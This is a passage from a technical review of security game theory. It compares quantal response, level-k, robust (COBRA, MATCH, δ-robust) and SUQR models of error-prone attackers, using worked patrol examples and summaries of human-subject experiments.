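At the tie, c = 2/3, a logit attacker behaves like the coin-tossing attacker in the previous section however large λ is, so the defender always loses 1.5 there. *Beyond Best Response* proves that the defender's best payoff against a logit attacker approaches the strong equilibrium's payoff as λ grows, provided the defender can approach that payoff using commitments that leave the attacker a single best response. But the defender has to choose a different commitment for each λ, because steering the attacker away from a tie takes a payoff gap of roughly 1/λ or more. In the patrol example, the best gap is 0.62 at λ = 5 and still about 0.12 at λ = 50.

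The air marshal example from the previous section doesn't meet the condition. When the marshal flies the three-flight route half the time, a logit attacker with a very high λ chooses each of that route's flights about a third of the time. The defender then averages about 16.7, compared with 50 under favourable tie-breaking.

The harm from ignoring such ties varies widely. *Beyond Best Response* used a network of 16 machines, several of them identical, and placed decoys according to a strong equilibrium. Under one version of the standard scoring system for software flaws, the equilibrium predicted a defender payoff of −63.1, but the defender got about −80 against logit attackers. Under a newer version, the predicted payoff was −76.9 and the actual payoff was about −77.4. The defender's losses from the tied machines were almost equal under the newer version and very unequal under the older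 one.

### When both players make mistakes

So far only the attacker has made mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, let every player respond with noise. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player's probabilities are a quantal response to the others' actual probabilities, so every player makes mistakes but also allows correctly for the mistakes of others.

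Goeree and colleagues use a matching game in which the row player wants to match and the column player wants to avoid a match. Matching on Up and Left gives the row player a payoff of 9 instead of the usual 1.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Down | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses Up half the time, exactly as if the prize were 1, because these probabilities must keep the column player indifferent. The column player chooses Left one time in six. Let q be the probability of Up and p the probability of Left. Up is better than Down by 12p − 2, and Left is better than Right by 2 − 4q. A logit equilibrium therefore has to satisfy both

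q = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(12p − 2))) and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(2 − 4q))).

At λ = 1, the solution is q ≈ 76% and p ≈ 26%. The row player favors Up because of its large prize. The column player knows this and mostly avoids Left, but not often enough to make Up unattractive. In laboratory versions of the game, people also choose Up more often when its prize is larger, which Nash equilibrium does not predict.

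McKelvey and Palfrey proved that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the noise disappears. In almost all games, a continuous path of logit equilibria also leads from λ = 0, where everyone chooses at random, to a single Nash equilibrium as λ increases.

The limit need not be trembling-hand perfect, even though every move has a positive probability along the way. Velez and Brown give a type of game in which one player has a clearly best move and the other is indifferent between their own moves in response. The following example uses our own payoffs.

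| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Top weakly dominates Bottom, so the only perfect equilibrium is Top and Left. But in a logit equilibrium the column player chooses Right with probability 1/(1 + e^λ), which is also Top's expected payoff advantage over Bottom. At λ = 5 this advantage is only 0.0067, and the row player chooses Top 50.8% of the time. At λ = 10 the row player chooses Top 50.01% of the time. As λ grows, the row player becomes more sensitive to payoffs, but Top's advantage shrinks much faster than this sensitivity grows, so in the limit the row player chooses the dominated move half the time.

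Selten's definition requires players to respond fully to even the smallest advantage, while logit players do so only if it is large compared with 1/λ. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) removes this difference by adding forced trembles. Each player responds to a version of the others' strategies in which every plan has some minimum probability, and these minimums shrink slowly enough for the limit to be perfect in the payoff table.

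Whether the logit limit needs this repair depends on what the limit is used for. Velez and Brown cite many experiments, and field data from school and career choices, in which people persistently choose weakly dominated moves. A theory that allows some of these moves may describe people's behavior better than one that excludes them all.

Quantal response equilibrium has a separate version for game trees, in which an independent agent responds with noise at each information set, as in Selten's agent normal form. *Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria* (Turocy, 2010) shows that if these equilibria converge as the noise vanishes, the limit is a sequential equilibrium. The noise determines the beliefs that a player needs at unreached positions.

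### Can the model fit anything?

Quantal response equilibrium often fits experimental data much better than Nash equilibrium. Haile and colleagues asked how impressive this is, and proved that if the analyst can choose the noise freely, quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any single game in table form, provided that every move has some chance of being played. This remains true if the noise must average zero and be independent across moves, or if it must have the same distribution for every move but can be correlated between them.

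In a simple construction by Goeree and colleagues, option 1 is worth 1 and option 2 is worth 2. Only option 1 has noise, which is +2 with probability p and −2p/(1 − p) otherwise, so it averages zero. Option 1 then looks better with probability p. To make the worse option win 90% of the time, the analyst sets its noise to +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 otherwise.

Their reply is to restrict the responses directly. A *regular* quantal response has four properties:

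- every move has a positive probability
- probabilities change smoothly with payoffs
- raising a move's payoff while the other payoffs stay fixed makes that move more likely
- a move with a higher payoff is more likely than one with a lower payoff.

The last property, *monotonicity*, rules out the rigged example. Together these properties can greatly restrict the possible equilibria, even without a formula. In the matching game with a prize of 9, any regular equilibrium must have Up between 50% and 100% and Left between 17% and 50%. That region covers only a sixth of all possible pairs of probabilities. The probability of Up must also increase with its prize.

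Noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every move always produces monotonicity, but other plausible kinds of noise can violate it. Suppose that three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and a person judges the last two accurately but has only a vague idea of the first. The first will sometimes look better than the third, but the second almost never will, so the person will choose the worst option more often than the middle one. Goeree and colleagues know of no systematic evidence of such behaviour. But attackers may well know some targets much better than others, so a defender should check monotonicity against the data.

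Monotonicity also restricts which mistakes are more likely less tightly than Myerson's rule does. Velez and Brown define an *empirical equilibrium* as a Nash equilibrium that play can approach while satisfying a weak form of monotonicity. They prove that these are exactly the limits of regular quantal response equilibria as the noise disappears. In Myerson's three-move game, Middle and Centre survives if slips to Left are no more than twice as common as slips to Right. Monotonicity requires only that slips to Left, the mistake that loses less, be more common, so the equilibrium is empirical. If the payoffs of −9 were −8 instead, it would not qualify. The logit formula rules it out in both cases, because the slip that loses more becomes far rarer than the other as λ grows.

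In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) later called the criticism irrelevant in practice because almost every application assumes independent and identically distributed noise. This reply answers the charge that the model can fit anything, but Haile and colleagues had also noted that many studies estimate a new λ for every version of an experiment, and that a single noise distribution often predicts poorly across different games. Haile and colleagues recommend tests that hold the noise fixed while the payoffs change.

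We think this is the test that matters to a defender, because the patrol calculation assumes that fewer attacks will go to B if A's lead widens. A good fit at one patrol can't support that assumption, since the fixed-rate model fits equally well. A defender can learn which model is right only by comparing attacks under different patrols.

### Identical targets

The logit formula is sensitive to how the analyst counts targets, because the ratio between two targets' probabilities doesn't depend on which other targets are available. This property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, and Haile and colleagues note that economists have objected to it since 1960.

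Suppose the substation at B has two identical transformers and the analyst lists them as separate targets, each as valuable and as well guarded as B was before. At c = 0.46 and λ = 5, this raises the predicted chance of an attack on B from 4.3% to 8.3%, even though only the description of the site has changed. With ten copies, the chance becomes 31%.

Whether this is wrong depends on where the errors come from. If the attacker misjudges each transformer separately, more transformers give B more chances to look better than A. But if the attacker misjudges the substation as a whole, the error is the same for all its transformers, and their number doesn't matter.

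*Nested logit* allows for both possibilities. The analyst puts similar targets into groups, and the noise within a group can be correlated. A group of n identical targets counts as n^s separate ones, where s runs from 1 for independent noise to 0 for completely shared noise. With s = 1/2, splitting B in two raises its total probability only from 4.3% to 6.0%. The control cost derivation suggests dividing B's default probability between the two copies, which keeps the total at 4.3%.

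But the grouping can conflict with monotonicity. Suppose A is worth 1 to the attacker, two copies of B are worth 1.01 each and share all their noise, and λ = 5. The attacker goes to B about 51% of the time, or 26% for each copy, and to A about 49%. So A is more likely than either copy, although it is worth less. Haile and colleagues list nested logit among the models that violate monotonicity, so an analyst who adopts it to deal with copies can no longer rely on all four properties of regular responses.

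In the network studied in *Beyond Best Response*, the logit attacker splits attacks equally among five tied machines, three of one kind and two of another, so the first kind receives 60% of the attacks. If the attacker chose a kind first and then a machine, as in nested logit, each kind would receive 50%. The study uses the simpler formula because nested logit takes more computation.

### Errors of reasoning

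Logit players evaluate their options with noise, but in equilibrium they have correct beliefs about everyone else. In *level-k* models, players choose without error, but their beliefs about others come from a limited number of steps of reasoning. A level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player chooses a best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses a best response to level 1, and so on. In the related *cognitive hierarchy* model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong introduced in 2004, each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels.

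Suppose the attacker in the patrol example can't observe the guard. A level-1 attacker assumes the guard is equally likely to be at either target. Attacking A then seems worth 1 and attacking B 1/2, so the attacker chooses A. A level-1 defender expects a random attack and always guards B, where an unguarded attack does the most damage. A level-2 attacker expects the guard at B and also attacks A. A level-2 defender expects the level-1 attack on A and always guards A. A level-3 attacker expects that and attacks B, and the defender loses 4.

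Attacks on B therefore have different causes in the two models. A logit attacker hits B because it happened to look better that time, and the standard model draws new noise for the next attack. A level-3 attacker has a settled belief about the defender that leads it to hit B, and it will do so again unless that belief changes. Binmore thought independent trembles could not explain this kind of repeated behaviour.

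The number of steps of reasoning should matter less when the defender commits in public, because attackers at every level above 0 then choose the same best response. Level-k reasoning is more relevant to attackers who strike without watching first, or who don't believe what they have seen.

*Beyond Best Response* tested how much the choice of error model matters in its network by comparing the strong equilibrium's decoy placement with the placement that is best against a logit attacker with λ = 2. The logit placement did better against attackers with normally distributed noise and attackers who accept any target close to the best. It did slightly worse, by 0.12 to 0.24 points on payoffs of around −78 or better, against a level-1 attacker and attackers who choose the best target except for a fixed rate of random errors. These attackers put a large fixed share of their attacks on a single target,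 so the defender gains little by making other targets less tempting.

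## Planning for the worst mistake

A fixed error rate and the logit formula lead to very different patrols, and a record of attacks under a single patrol can't show which model is right. A defender can avoid choosing between them by listing the attacks that seem possible, without assigning probabilities, and picking the commitment with the best worst-case result against them. This is called a *robust commitment*.

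The most cautious list contains every target. In the patrol example, where the guard spends a share c of the time at A, the defender loses 1 − c from an attack on A and 4c from an attack on B. The larger of these losses is smallest when the two are equal, at c = 0.2, where the expected loss is 0.8 whatever the attacker does. This *maximin* commitment requires no knowledge of the attacker, but the defender loses much more than necessary if the attacker reasons well. An exact attacker would go to A, and a defender who predicted this could keep the loss close to 0.33.

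A less cautious defender lists only the targets that are nearly as good for the attacker as the best one. Suppose the attacker might choose any target worth within 0.5 of the best. A's lead over B is 2 − 3c, so B is on the list when c is at least 0.5. With c just under 0.5, only A is on the list and the expected loss is just over 0.5. At c = 0.5, the worst-case loss jumps to 2.

| Margin within which the attacker may choose | Best share of time at A | Worst expected loss |
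|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1.4 or more | 0.20 | 0.80 |

(In every row but the last, the guard's share has to be slightly below the figure shown.)

### COBRA: any reply close to the best

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, turned this idea into an algorithm called COBRA. If x is the commitment, and U_d and U_a are the defender's and attacker's expected payoffs, COBRA solves

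max over x of min over j in N(x) of U_d(x, j),

where N(x) contains every target j for which U_a(x, j) is within ε of the attacker's best. If ε is large enough, N(x) contains every target and the solution is maximin. In a zero-sum game ε makes no difference, because the attacker's best reply is already the worst one for the defender.

COBRA also allows for attackers who have seen little of the patrol. Psychologists have found that people who know nothing about a set of events tend to treat them as equally likely, and that they give up this assumption slowly. COBRA therefore supposes that the attacker responds to

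xᵢ′ = α × (1/n) + (1 − α) × xᵢ

instead of the true probability xᵢ, where n is the number of pure strategies the defender can mix. With α = 0.5, an attacker facing a patrol of c = 0.6 would act as if c were 0.55. In principle α should be 1 for an attacker who has seen nothing and 0 for one who knows the probabilities.

Pita and colleagues contrast their approach, COBRA, with trembling-hand perfection. Selten's players guard against mistakes that are unrelated to one another, whereas COBRA predicts which mistakes are likely and chooses a strategy to guard against those.

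In tests of COBRA, 218 people played 2,960 games. Each participant tried to steal treasure from behind one of eight doors, three of which had guards. The games used four sets of payoffs, and participants either saw the guards' positions 0, 5 or 20 times or were told the exact probabilities. COBRA was compared mainly with DOBSS, the program then used to schedule patrols at Los Angeles airport, which assumes an attacker who makes no mistakes and breaks ties in the defender's favour.

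With the first set of payoffs and known probabilities, the defender averaged −2.19 with DOBSS and −0.33 with a version of COBRA. The next table helps explain the gap by showing the payoff each method assumed and how often people chose a door that gave the defender at least that much.

| Method | Payoff it counted on | Share of people whose choice gave at least that |
|---|---|---|
| DOBSS | 0.39 | 12.5% |
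| COBRA without anchoring | −0.36 | 70% |
| Maximin | −1.63 | 100% |

DOBSS counted on a reply that few people made, while maximin was always right but promised little.

The results are weaker evidence for the worst-case idea than they first appear. Three of the four payoff sets were designed so that small departures from the predicted reply would hurt the defender. Even so, DOBSS significantly outperformed the other methods in one of those three when participants knew the probabilities. (A later version of COBRA, tried on 40 new people, averaged −1.35 against −1.5 for DOBSS.) The version that averaged −0.33 also used α = 0.37, although its opponents knew the probabilities and α should have been 0. Pita and colleagues suggest that people struggle to reason about complicated patrols. If so, part of COBRA's success came from simplifying the patrol.

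### MATCH: a limit that grows with the mistake

COBRA gives no protection beyond its margin. In the patrol example with ε = 0.5, the guard spends just under half the time at A. An attacker willing to give up slightly more than 0.5 can hit B, and the defender then loses almost 2.

In 2012, Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, replaced the cutoff with a sliding limit. Their algorithm, MATCH, maximises the defender's payoff γ against the attacker's best target q, subject to

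γ − U_d(x, j) ≤ β × (U_a(x, q) − U_a(x, j))

for every target j that isn't fully covered. The right-hand side is β times what the attacker gives up by choosing j. With β = 1, a mistake can therefore cost the defender no more than it costs the attacker.

In the patrol example, an attacker who hits B instead of A gives up 2 − 3c and costs the defender an extra 4c − (1 − c) = 5c − 1. Setting β(2 − 3c) equal to 5c − 1 gives

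c = (2β + 1)/(3β + 5).

At β = 0 this is 0.2, the maximin patrol, and it approaches 2/3 as β grows. At β = 1 it is 0.375. The defender then loses 0.625 from an attack on A and 1.5 from an attack on B. The difference, 0.875, equals what the attacker gives up by attacking B instead of A.

The table compares this patrol with the others against several attackers.

| Patrol | c | Loss to an exact attacker | Loss to a logit attacker, λ = 5 | Loss to a logit attacker, λ = 1 | Loss if the attacker hits B |
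|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned for an exact attacker | Just under 2/3 | 0.33 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.67 |
| Any reply within 0.5 | Just under 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 2.00 |
| Best for logit, λ = 5 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.84 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 0.375 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.50 |
| Maximin | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If λ is 5, MATCH loses only 0.04 more than the patrol designed for that attacker, and it does better than that patrol if λ is 1.

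Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with BRQR, an algorithm that chooses the best commitment against a logit attacker. They recruited 363 people online, who played 8,823 games against guards protecting three of eight gates. Participants saw all the payoffs and the guards' probabilities, and had unlimited time to choose. MATCH used β = 1 throughout, and BRQR used a λ of about 0.75, estimated in earlier work.

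MATCH did significantly better than BRQR on two of the four sets of payoffs from that earlier work, with no significant difference on the other two. Pita and colleagues then generated 1,000 new sets and selected 100, ranging from sets where the two algorithms nearly agreed to sets where they differed most. MATCH did significantly better on 42 of these and BRQR on 6, with no significant difference on the other 52.

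BRQR may have lost because its λ was wrong. A statistical test rejected its predicted distribution of attacks in 83 of the 100 games. Pita and colleagues therefore picked 15 games that MATCH had won and estimated λ separately for each. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a value fitted to one set of payoffs was unreliable for another. In a rematch with 41 people, MATCH again did significantly better in 8 games, with no significant difference in the other 7.

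This is good evidence that MATCH performs better against people than a logit model with a single λ. It is weaker evidence against modelling attackers at all, because the logit predictions failed the statistical test in all 15 games even with a separate λ for each, and a better model might have beaten MATCH. The next section describes *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013), which compares MATCH with a richer model.

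### What a margin costs

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) studies the near-best rule in general, without COBRA's anchoring. In a *δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium*, the attacker may pick any reply whose payoff to the attacker is less than δ below the best, and the defender chooses the commitment with the best worst-case result.

The word "strictly" matters because, if a reply exactly δ below the best also counted, the patrol example would have no best commitment for δ = 0.5, just as it has no weak Stackelberg equilibrium. Under the strict rule, B no longer counts when c is exactly 0.5, so the defender can choose that value and lose 0.5. Gan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists under this rule. COBRA's program instead lets the optimiser include or exclude a borderline reply. Gan and colleagues object that the attacker then breaks ties against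 the defender inside the margin but in the defender's favour at its edge.

The defender's guaranteed payoff never rises as δ grows. It starts at or below the strong equilibrium's payoff and falls towards the maximin payoff. How fast it falls depends on the *inducibility gap*, Δ. This is the largest number such that, for each of the attacker's moves, some commitment by the defender makes that move better for the attacker than every other move by at least Δ. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is smaller than Δ, the guarantee is at most δ/Δ below the strong equilibrium's payoff.

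The proof mixes two commitments, as von Stengel and Zamir do in their argument about ties. The defender plays a commitment that puts the wanted reply ahead by Δ for a fraction δ/Δ of the time, and plays the strong equilibrium the rest of the time. The wanted reply then leads by at least δ on average. To get a lead of 0.5 in the patrol example, the guard stays at B a quarter of the time and plays c = 2/3 the rest of the time, so overall c = 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.5.

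Once δ reaches Δ, the guarantee can drop suddenly. If Δ is zero, even a tiny margin can cause a large drop. In the earlier air marshal example, Δ is zero because no schedule could make flight 2 strictly best for the attacker. However small δ is, the robust payoff stays below about 8.79, compared with 50 in the strong equilibrium.

A defender can't always avoid these calculations by using a standard commitment. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which both the strong equilibrium and maximin fall short of the robust guarantee by at least a quarter of the payoff range.

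Computing the robust commitment is hard. Gan and colleagues' exact method solves a separate linear program for each possible list of near-best replies, so its running time can grow exponentially with the number of targets. They prove that even approximating the commitment closely is NP-hard in general, but they give an approximation method whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially. Bulinski and colleagues recommend robust methods because optimal mixed commitments usually depend on ties, but warn that these methods don't scale.

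### Choosing the set

The size of the set is also a guess. Pita and colleagues set ε to 2.5 in the COBRA tests partly because this put three or four of the eight doors on the list, and they left a better method to future work. They did the same for β in MATCH. The value of β also depends on how the analyst scales payoffs. If the analyst doubles all the attacker's payoffs, β = 1 allows the defender's extra loss to be twice as large, although nothing about the attacker has changed.

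In the patrol example, choosing too small a margin can be much worse than choosing too large a one. Each unnecessary 0.1 of margin adds only about 0.03 to the loss from an exact attacker, but if the margin is too small, an attack on B can raise the loss from 0.5 to 2. A defender who is unsure should therefore choose a wide margin, unless exact attackers are much more likely than careless ones.

The defender can also base the margin on something it can estimate. Suppose attackers who watch the guard misjudge c by at most 0.1. They then misjudge A's lead by at most 0.3, so the target they choose is always within 0.3 of the best. With that margin, the defender should set c to about 0.57 and expect to lose 0.43. Gan and colleagues note more generally that small errors about payoffs or probabilities lead only to slightly worse replies, so one margin can cover several kinds of error.

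A defender who is unsure what the attacker wants can state a range for each payoff. Kiekintveld and Kreinovich (2011), in *Efficient Approximation for Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, assume that the attacker knows their own payoffs and replies exactly, while the defender knows only an interval for each payoff. The defender then has to consider every target that could be the attacker's best choice for some payoffs in the intervals. Suppose a successful attack on A is worth between 1.5 and 2.5 to the attacker, one on B is worth between 0.5 and 1.5, and a failed attack is worth nothing. If the defender guards A with probability c and B otherwise, attacking A is worth at least 1.5(1 − c) and attacking B at most 1.5c, so the defender can rule out B when c is below 0.5.

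Their algorithm avoids checking every possible list. It picks a level of loss and tests whether the defender has enough guards to achieve it. To limit the loss to 0.5 in this example, the guard must be at A half the time. If attackers might choose B, it would need a guard 87.5% of the time, which is more than the guard has left. But guarding B for the other half of the time makes it no better than A for any attacker, so one guard is just enough. The algorithm repeats this test with different losses until it finds the smallest achievable one. It handled 10,000 targets in half the time that an exact method took for 300. This speed depends on two restrictions: guards can go anywhere, and a failed attack is worth zero to both sides.

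Sometimes a defender can shorten the list without choosing any number. In *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, Qian, Haskell and Tambe (2015) consider attackers who may accept a lower average gain in return for a better chance of success. They cite evidence of this caution in terrorist groups, including Al Qaeda. The defender doesn't know how cautious the attacker is, so their strategy guards against every degree of risk aversion.

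In the patrol example, attacking A gives the attacker 2 with probability 1 − c, and attacking B gives 1 with probability c. If c is at most 0.5, A gives a larger payoff with at least as high a probability, so any attacker who prefers more to less will choose A. If c is above 0.5, B is more likely to give a payoff, and a sufficiently cautious attacker will choose it. The robust patrol is therefore c = 0.5, with a loss of 0.5.

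Intervals would miss some of this structure. Qian and colleagues describe two targets that are each covered half the time. The first gives the attacker 1 for success and −2 for failure, and the second gives 2 and −1. No attacker who prefers higher payoffs would choose the first, but a model that lets each payoff vary separately by a point still treats both as possible choices. The objection about guesswork is therefore strongest when the defender has no idea why an attacker might depart from the best reply.

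### A logit commitment with the wrong attacker

A defender can also keep the logit formula and measure the harm it does when it is wrong. *Beyond Best Response*, published in August 2026, tests this on its 16-machine decoy network and a smaller 8-machine one. Each network is played once with payoffs from the older scores for software flaws and once with payoffs from the newer scores, which gives four games.

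In each game, the defender assumed one of six values of λ from 0.5 to 50, and the attacker's true λ was one of the same six, giving 36 pairings per game and 144 overall. The logit commitment gave the defender a higher payoff than the strong equilibrium's commitment in all 144.

In the 16-machine game with the newer scores, the gains ranged from 0.03 to 0.49. The average was 0.19 on payoffs of about −77, an improvement of about a quarter of one per cent. The gain was largest when the assumed and true λ were both 50, and smallest when the defender assumed a λ of 1 and the true λ was 50.

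Winning all 144 comparisons is weaker evidence than 144 independent wins would be. The strong equilibrium's commitment doesn't depend on λ, and in this game its payoff stayed between −77.45 and −77.41 for every true λ of the attacker. Its weakness was the five-way tie described earlier, which a logit attacker splits equally at any λ. The 36 wins within a game therefore largely repeat one finding, and all four games use the same eight flaws.

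The gain was much larger in the 16-machine game with the older scores, where the tied machines differ more in value to the defender. When λ was in fact 2, the logit commitment for λ = 2 earned −65.5, compared with about −80 for the strong equilibrium's commitment, a gain of roughly 14 points, or 18%.

Against the full set of 18 attackers, which includes logit attackers as well as the non-logit ones from the previous section, the λ = 2 commitment did better than the strong equilibrium's commitment in 12 cases, narrowly worse in four, and effectively tied in two. The largest gain, 1.08 points, came against an attacker who picked whichever near-best target was worst for the defender. A δ-robust commitment prepares for this attacker, so one with the same margin would have done at least as well. The study tested neither a δ-robust commitment nor MATCH.

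The four losses were to the level-1 attacker and to three attackers with fixed rates of random error. Repeating the comparison with eight different settings for payoffs and costs did not change which kinds of attacker produced the gains and which produced the losses.

### The headline percentages

The gains look very different in the abstract of *Beyond Best Response*, which reports an advantage of 46% to 175%. These figures come from a separate exercise on the 16-machine network. The paper tried five values for each of five features of the game, such as the reward for catching an attacker. For each of the 25 settings, it averaged the defender's payoff over four values of the attacker's λ and expressed the logit commitment's gain as a percentage of the strong equilibrium's payoff.

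The percentages conflict with the study's other results. The 25 settings include the default ones, so the reported advantage there must be at least 77%. But the study's table of payoffs for the default settings gives an average of −77.25 for the logit commitment and −77.44 for the strong equilibrium's commitment, a difference of 0.25%. A 77% improvement would have raised the payoff from −77.44 to about −18.

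The study rebuilt the payoffs for each setting "with its own normalization", which may have caused the mismatch. If rescaling moves payoffs close to zero, a small gain becomes a large percentage. A gain of 0.19 is 0.25% of 77 but 95% of 0.2. Adding the same amount to every payoff would change the percentage without changing what either side should do. The study doesn't explain the mismatch, so a defender should not read the headline figure as a measure of the benefit. Its discussion describes the absolute margins as modest and presents the consistency of the wins as the main finding.

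### Averaging over λ or guarding against the worst

A defender who does not trust any single value of λ can use the logit formula in two ways. A Bayesian defender gives each plausible value a probability and chooses the commitment with the best average payoff. A maximin defender chooses the commitment whose lowest payoff across those values is highest. *Beyond Best Response* compared the two approaches on the 16-machine network with the newer scores, and its Bayesian defender gave equal weight to the six values of λ.

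| Commitment | Worst payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Strong equilibrium | −77.45 | −77.44 |
| Logit, λ = 2 | −77.36 | −77.25 |
| Bayesian over λ | −77.37 | −77.22 |
| Maximin over λ | −77.37 | −77.22 |

The Bayesian and maximin commitments were almost identical, and barely better than the commitment that assumes λ = 2, so a defender of this network has little reason to argue about which probabilities to assign to λ.

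But the patrol example gives a different answer with the same six values. The Bayesian patrol sets c at about 0.38 and loses 0.75 on average and 0.97 against the least favourable λ. The maximin patrol sets c at about 0.2 and loses 0.8 against every λ, almost exactly as if the defender had guarded against any possible attack. The Bayesian patrol therefore loses 0.05 less on average but 0.17 more in the worst case, so the choice between them depends on how likely the most error-prone attackers are.

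## How people acting as attackers err

Attacks on airports and ports are too rare to show how common error-prone attackers are. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which volunteers play the attacker for small sums of money, and most of the rest comes from poaching records kept by parks.

### Eight gates and three guards

In *Improved Computational Models of Human Behavior in Security Games* (2011), Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues had 40 people play 35 games each against patrols based on different assumptions about attackers. They extended the work in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013). As in the tests of COBRA and MATCH, participants chose one of eight gates, three of them guarded, and saw each gate's payoffs and its probability of being guarded. One gate, for example, was worth 8 if unguarded and −3 if guarded, and was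 guarded 59% of the time.

The larger study combined seven sets of payoffs with ten patrols, and at least 80 people recruited online played each of the 70 games. They earned 50 cents plus a bonus of a cent per point, which averaged $1.45. They saw their results only at the end, so they could not learn from success or failure.

Besides the logit formula, Yang and colleagues tested *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge risks. In its standard form, losses count about 2.25 times as much as gains, and people overrate small probabilities, treating a 10% chance as about 18%. In the model, the attacker picks the gate with the highest value after these adjustments.

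The table shows how often the patrol designed for a logit attacker with λ = 0.76 did better than the other patrols at the 10% significance level.

| Rival patrol | Payoff sets, out of 7, on which the logit patrol did significantly better |
|---|---|
| Planned for an exact attacker (DOBSS) | 6 |
| Maximin | 7 |
| COBRA | 5 |
| Prospect theory | 7 |
| Prospect theory, any gate close to the best | 4 |

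Only about a third of participants chose the gate with the highest average payoff. The logit formula always predicts the same favourite gate as the exact model, so it is no better at identifying people's favourite, but it predicts much more accurately how the other choices spread across the remaining gates. The basic version of prospect theory allows no spread, so its poor result is weak evidence on whether people distort risks in the way the theory describes. However, it also predicted the favourite correctly slightly less often than the exact model.

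COBRA's cutoff also caused losses. On one set of payoffs, it left a gate unguarded because an attacker would gain only 1 there, compared with an average of about 3.2 at the best gate. About 10% of participants chose the unguarded gate anyway, and the defender lost 6 each time.

These people may have liked being almost certain to succeed. Yang and colleagues therefore added a bonus to the logit formula for whichever gate has the least protection, and the fitted bonus was equivalent to about 1.3 points of average payoff. They tested the new formula with 80 people on four further sets of payoffs. On two of them, the ordinary logit patrol gave the least protection to a gate where a successful attack would hurt the defender badly, and more than 10% of participants attacked that gate. The patrol based on the new formula did significantly better on those two sets and about equally well on the others.

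### Coverage counts for more than average payoff

In their 2013 comparison with MATCH, Nguyen and colleagues went further and dropped average payoff altogether. In their model, *subjective utility quantal response* (SUQR), the attacker adds up three features of a target with separate weights. If xⱼ is the probability that target j is guarded, Rⱼ the attacker's reward for success and Pⱼ the penalty for failure, the probability of an attack on j is

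P(j) = e^(w₁xⱼ + w₂Rⱼ + w₃Pⱼ) / Σₖ e^(w₁xₖ + w₂Rₖ + w₃Pₖ).

Fitting the weights to the choices of 33 people in ten games with eight targets gave w₁ = −9.85, w₂ = 0.37 and w₃ = 0.15. Penalties are negative numbers, so a positive w₃ means larger penalties deter people.

The gate described above has a guard 59% of the time. An attacker who chooses it gains 8 if it is unguarded and loses 3 if it is guarded, so the average payoff is about 1.5. A second gate has the same average payoff if the attacker gains 2 when it is unguarded, loses 3 when it is guarded, and meets a guard 10% of the time. An ordinary logit attacker would choose the two about equally often, but SUQR predicts that people will choose the lightly guarded gate more than 13 times as often as the other.

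The formula can't be a literal account of careful reasoning, because it counts the penalty even at a gate that never has a guard, where the penalty is irrelevant. SUQR predicts that people will prefer an unguarded gate with a penalty of −1 to an otherwise identical one with a penalty of −10 by almost four to one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people use simple rules of thumb. In a test on 100 other sets of payoffs, SUQR's predictions were statistically compatible with people's choices in 51% of cases, compared with 8% for the ordinary logit formula.

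Nguyen and colleagues then compared patrols based on SUQR with patrols based on MATCH, which limits the defender's extra loss from an attacker's mistake to a multiple of the attacker's own loss. Each row of the table covers 22 sets of payoffs, which they chose partly because the competing methods recommended different patrols.

| Participants and game | SUQR significantly better | MATCH significantly better | No significant difference |
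|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 1 | 8 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 1 | 10 |

This reverses MATCH's earlier victory over the ordinary logit model, but most of SUQR's advantage seems to come from a better description of what attracts people, which a cautious method can use too. When Nguyen and colleagues also gave MATCH the SUQR weights and used SUQR to tune its limit, SUQR won on five sets of payoffs and lost on three. The results therefore don't show that averaging over an attacker's mistakes is better than guarding against the worst of them.

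The 27 experts had served in an elite unit of Israeli military intelligence. They earned more than the online workers in 34 of 44 games, but they were far from exact. The fitted λ was 0.91 for the experts and 0.77 for the workers, so with two targets one point apart, the experts would choose the better one 71% of the time and the workers 68%. On all 22 sets of payoffs, the SUQR patrol did better against the experts than the patrol planned for an exact attacker, and the difference was significant on 19.

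The table below shows how SUQR affects the two-target patrol, where the guard spends a share c of the time at A. It uses the original weights and multiplies the attacker's payoffs by five, so that A is worth 10 and B is worth 5, roughly the scale of the experiments.

| Patrol | c | Chance of an attack on B | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned for an exact attacker | Just under 2/3 | 81% | 2.22 |
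| Best for logit, λ = 5 | 0.46 | 7% | 0.63 |
| Best for SUQR | 0.43 | 4% | 0.61 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 0.375 | 1% | 0.64 |

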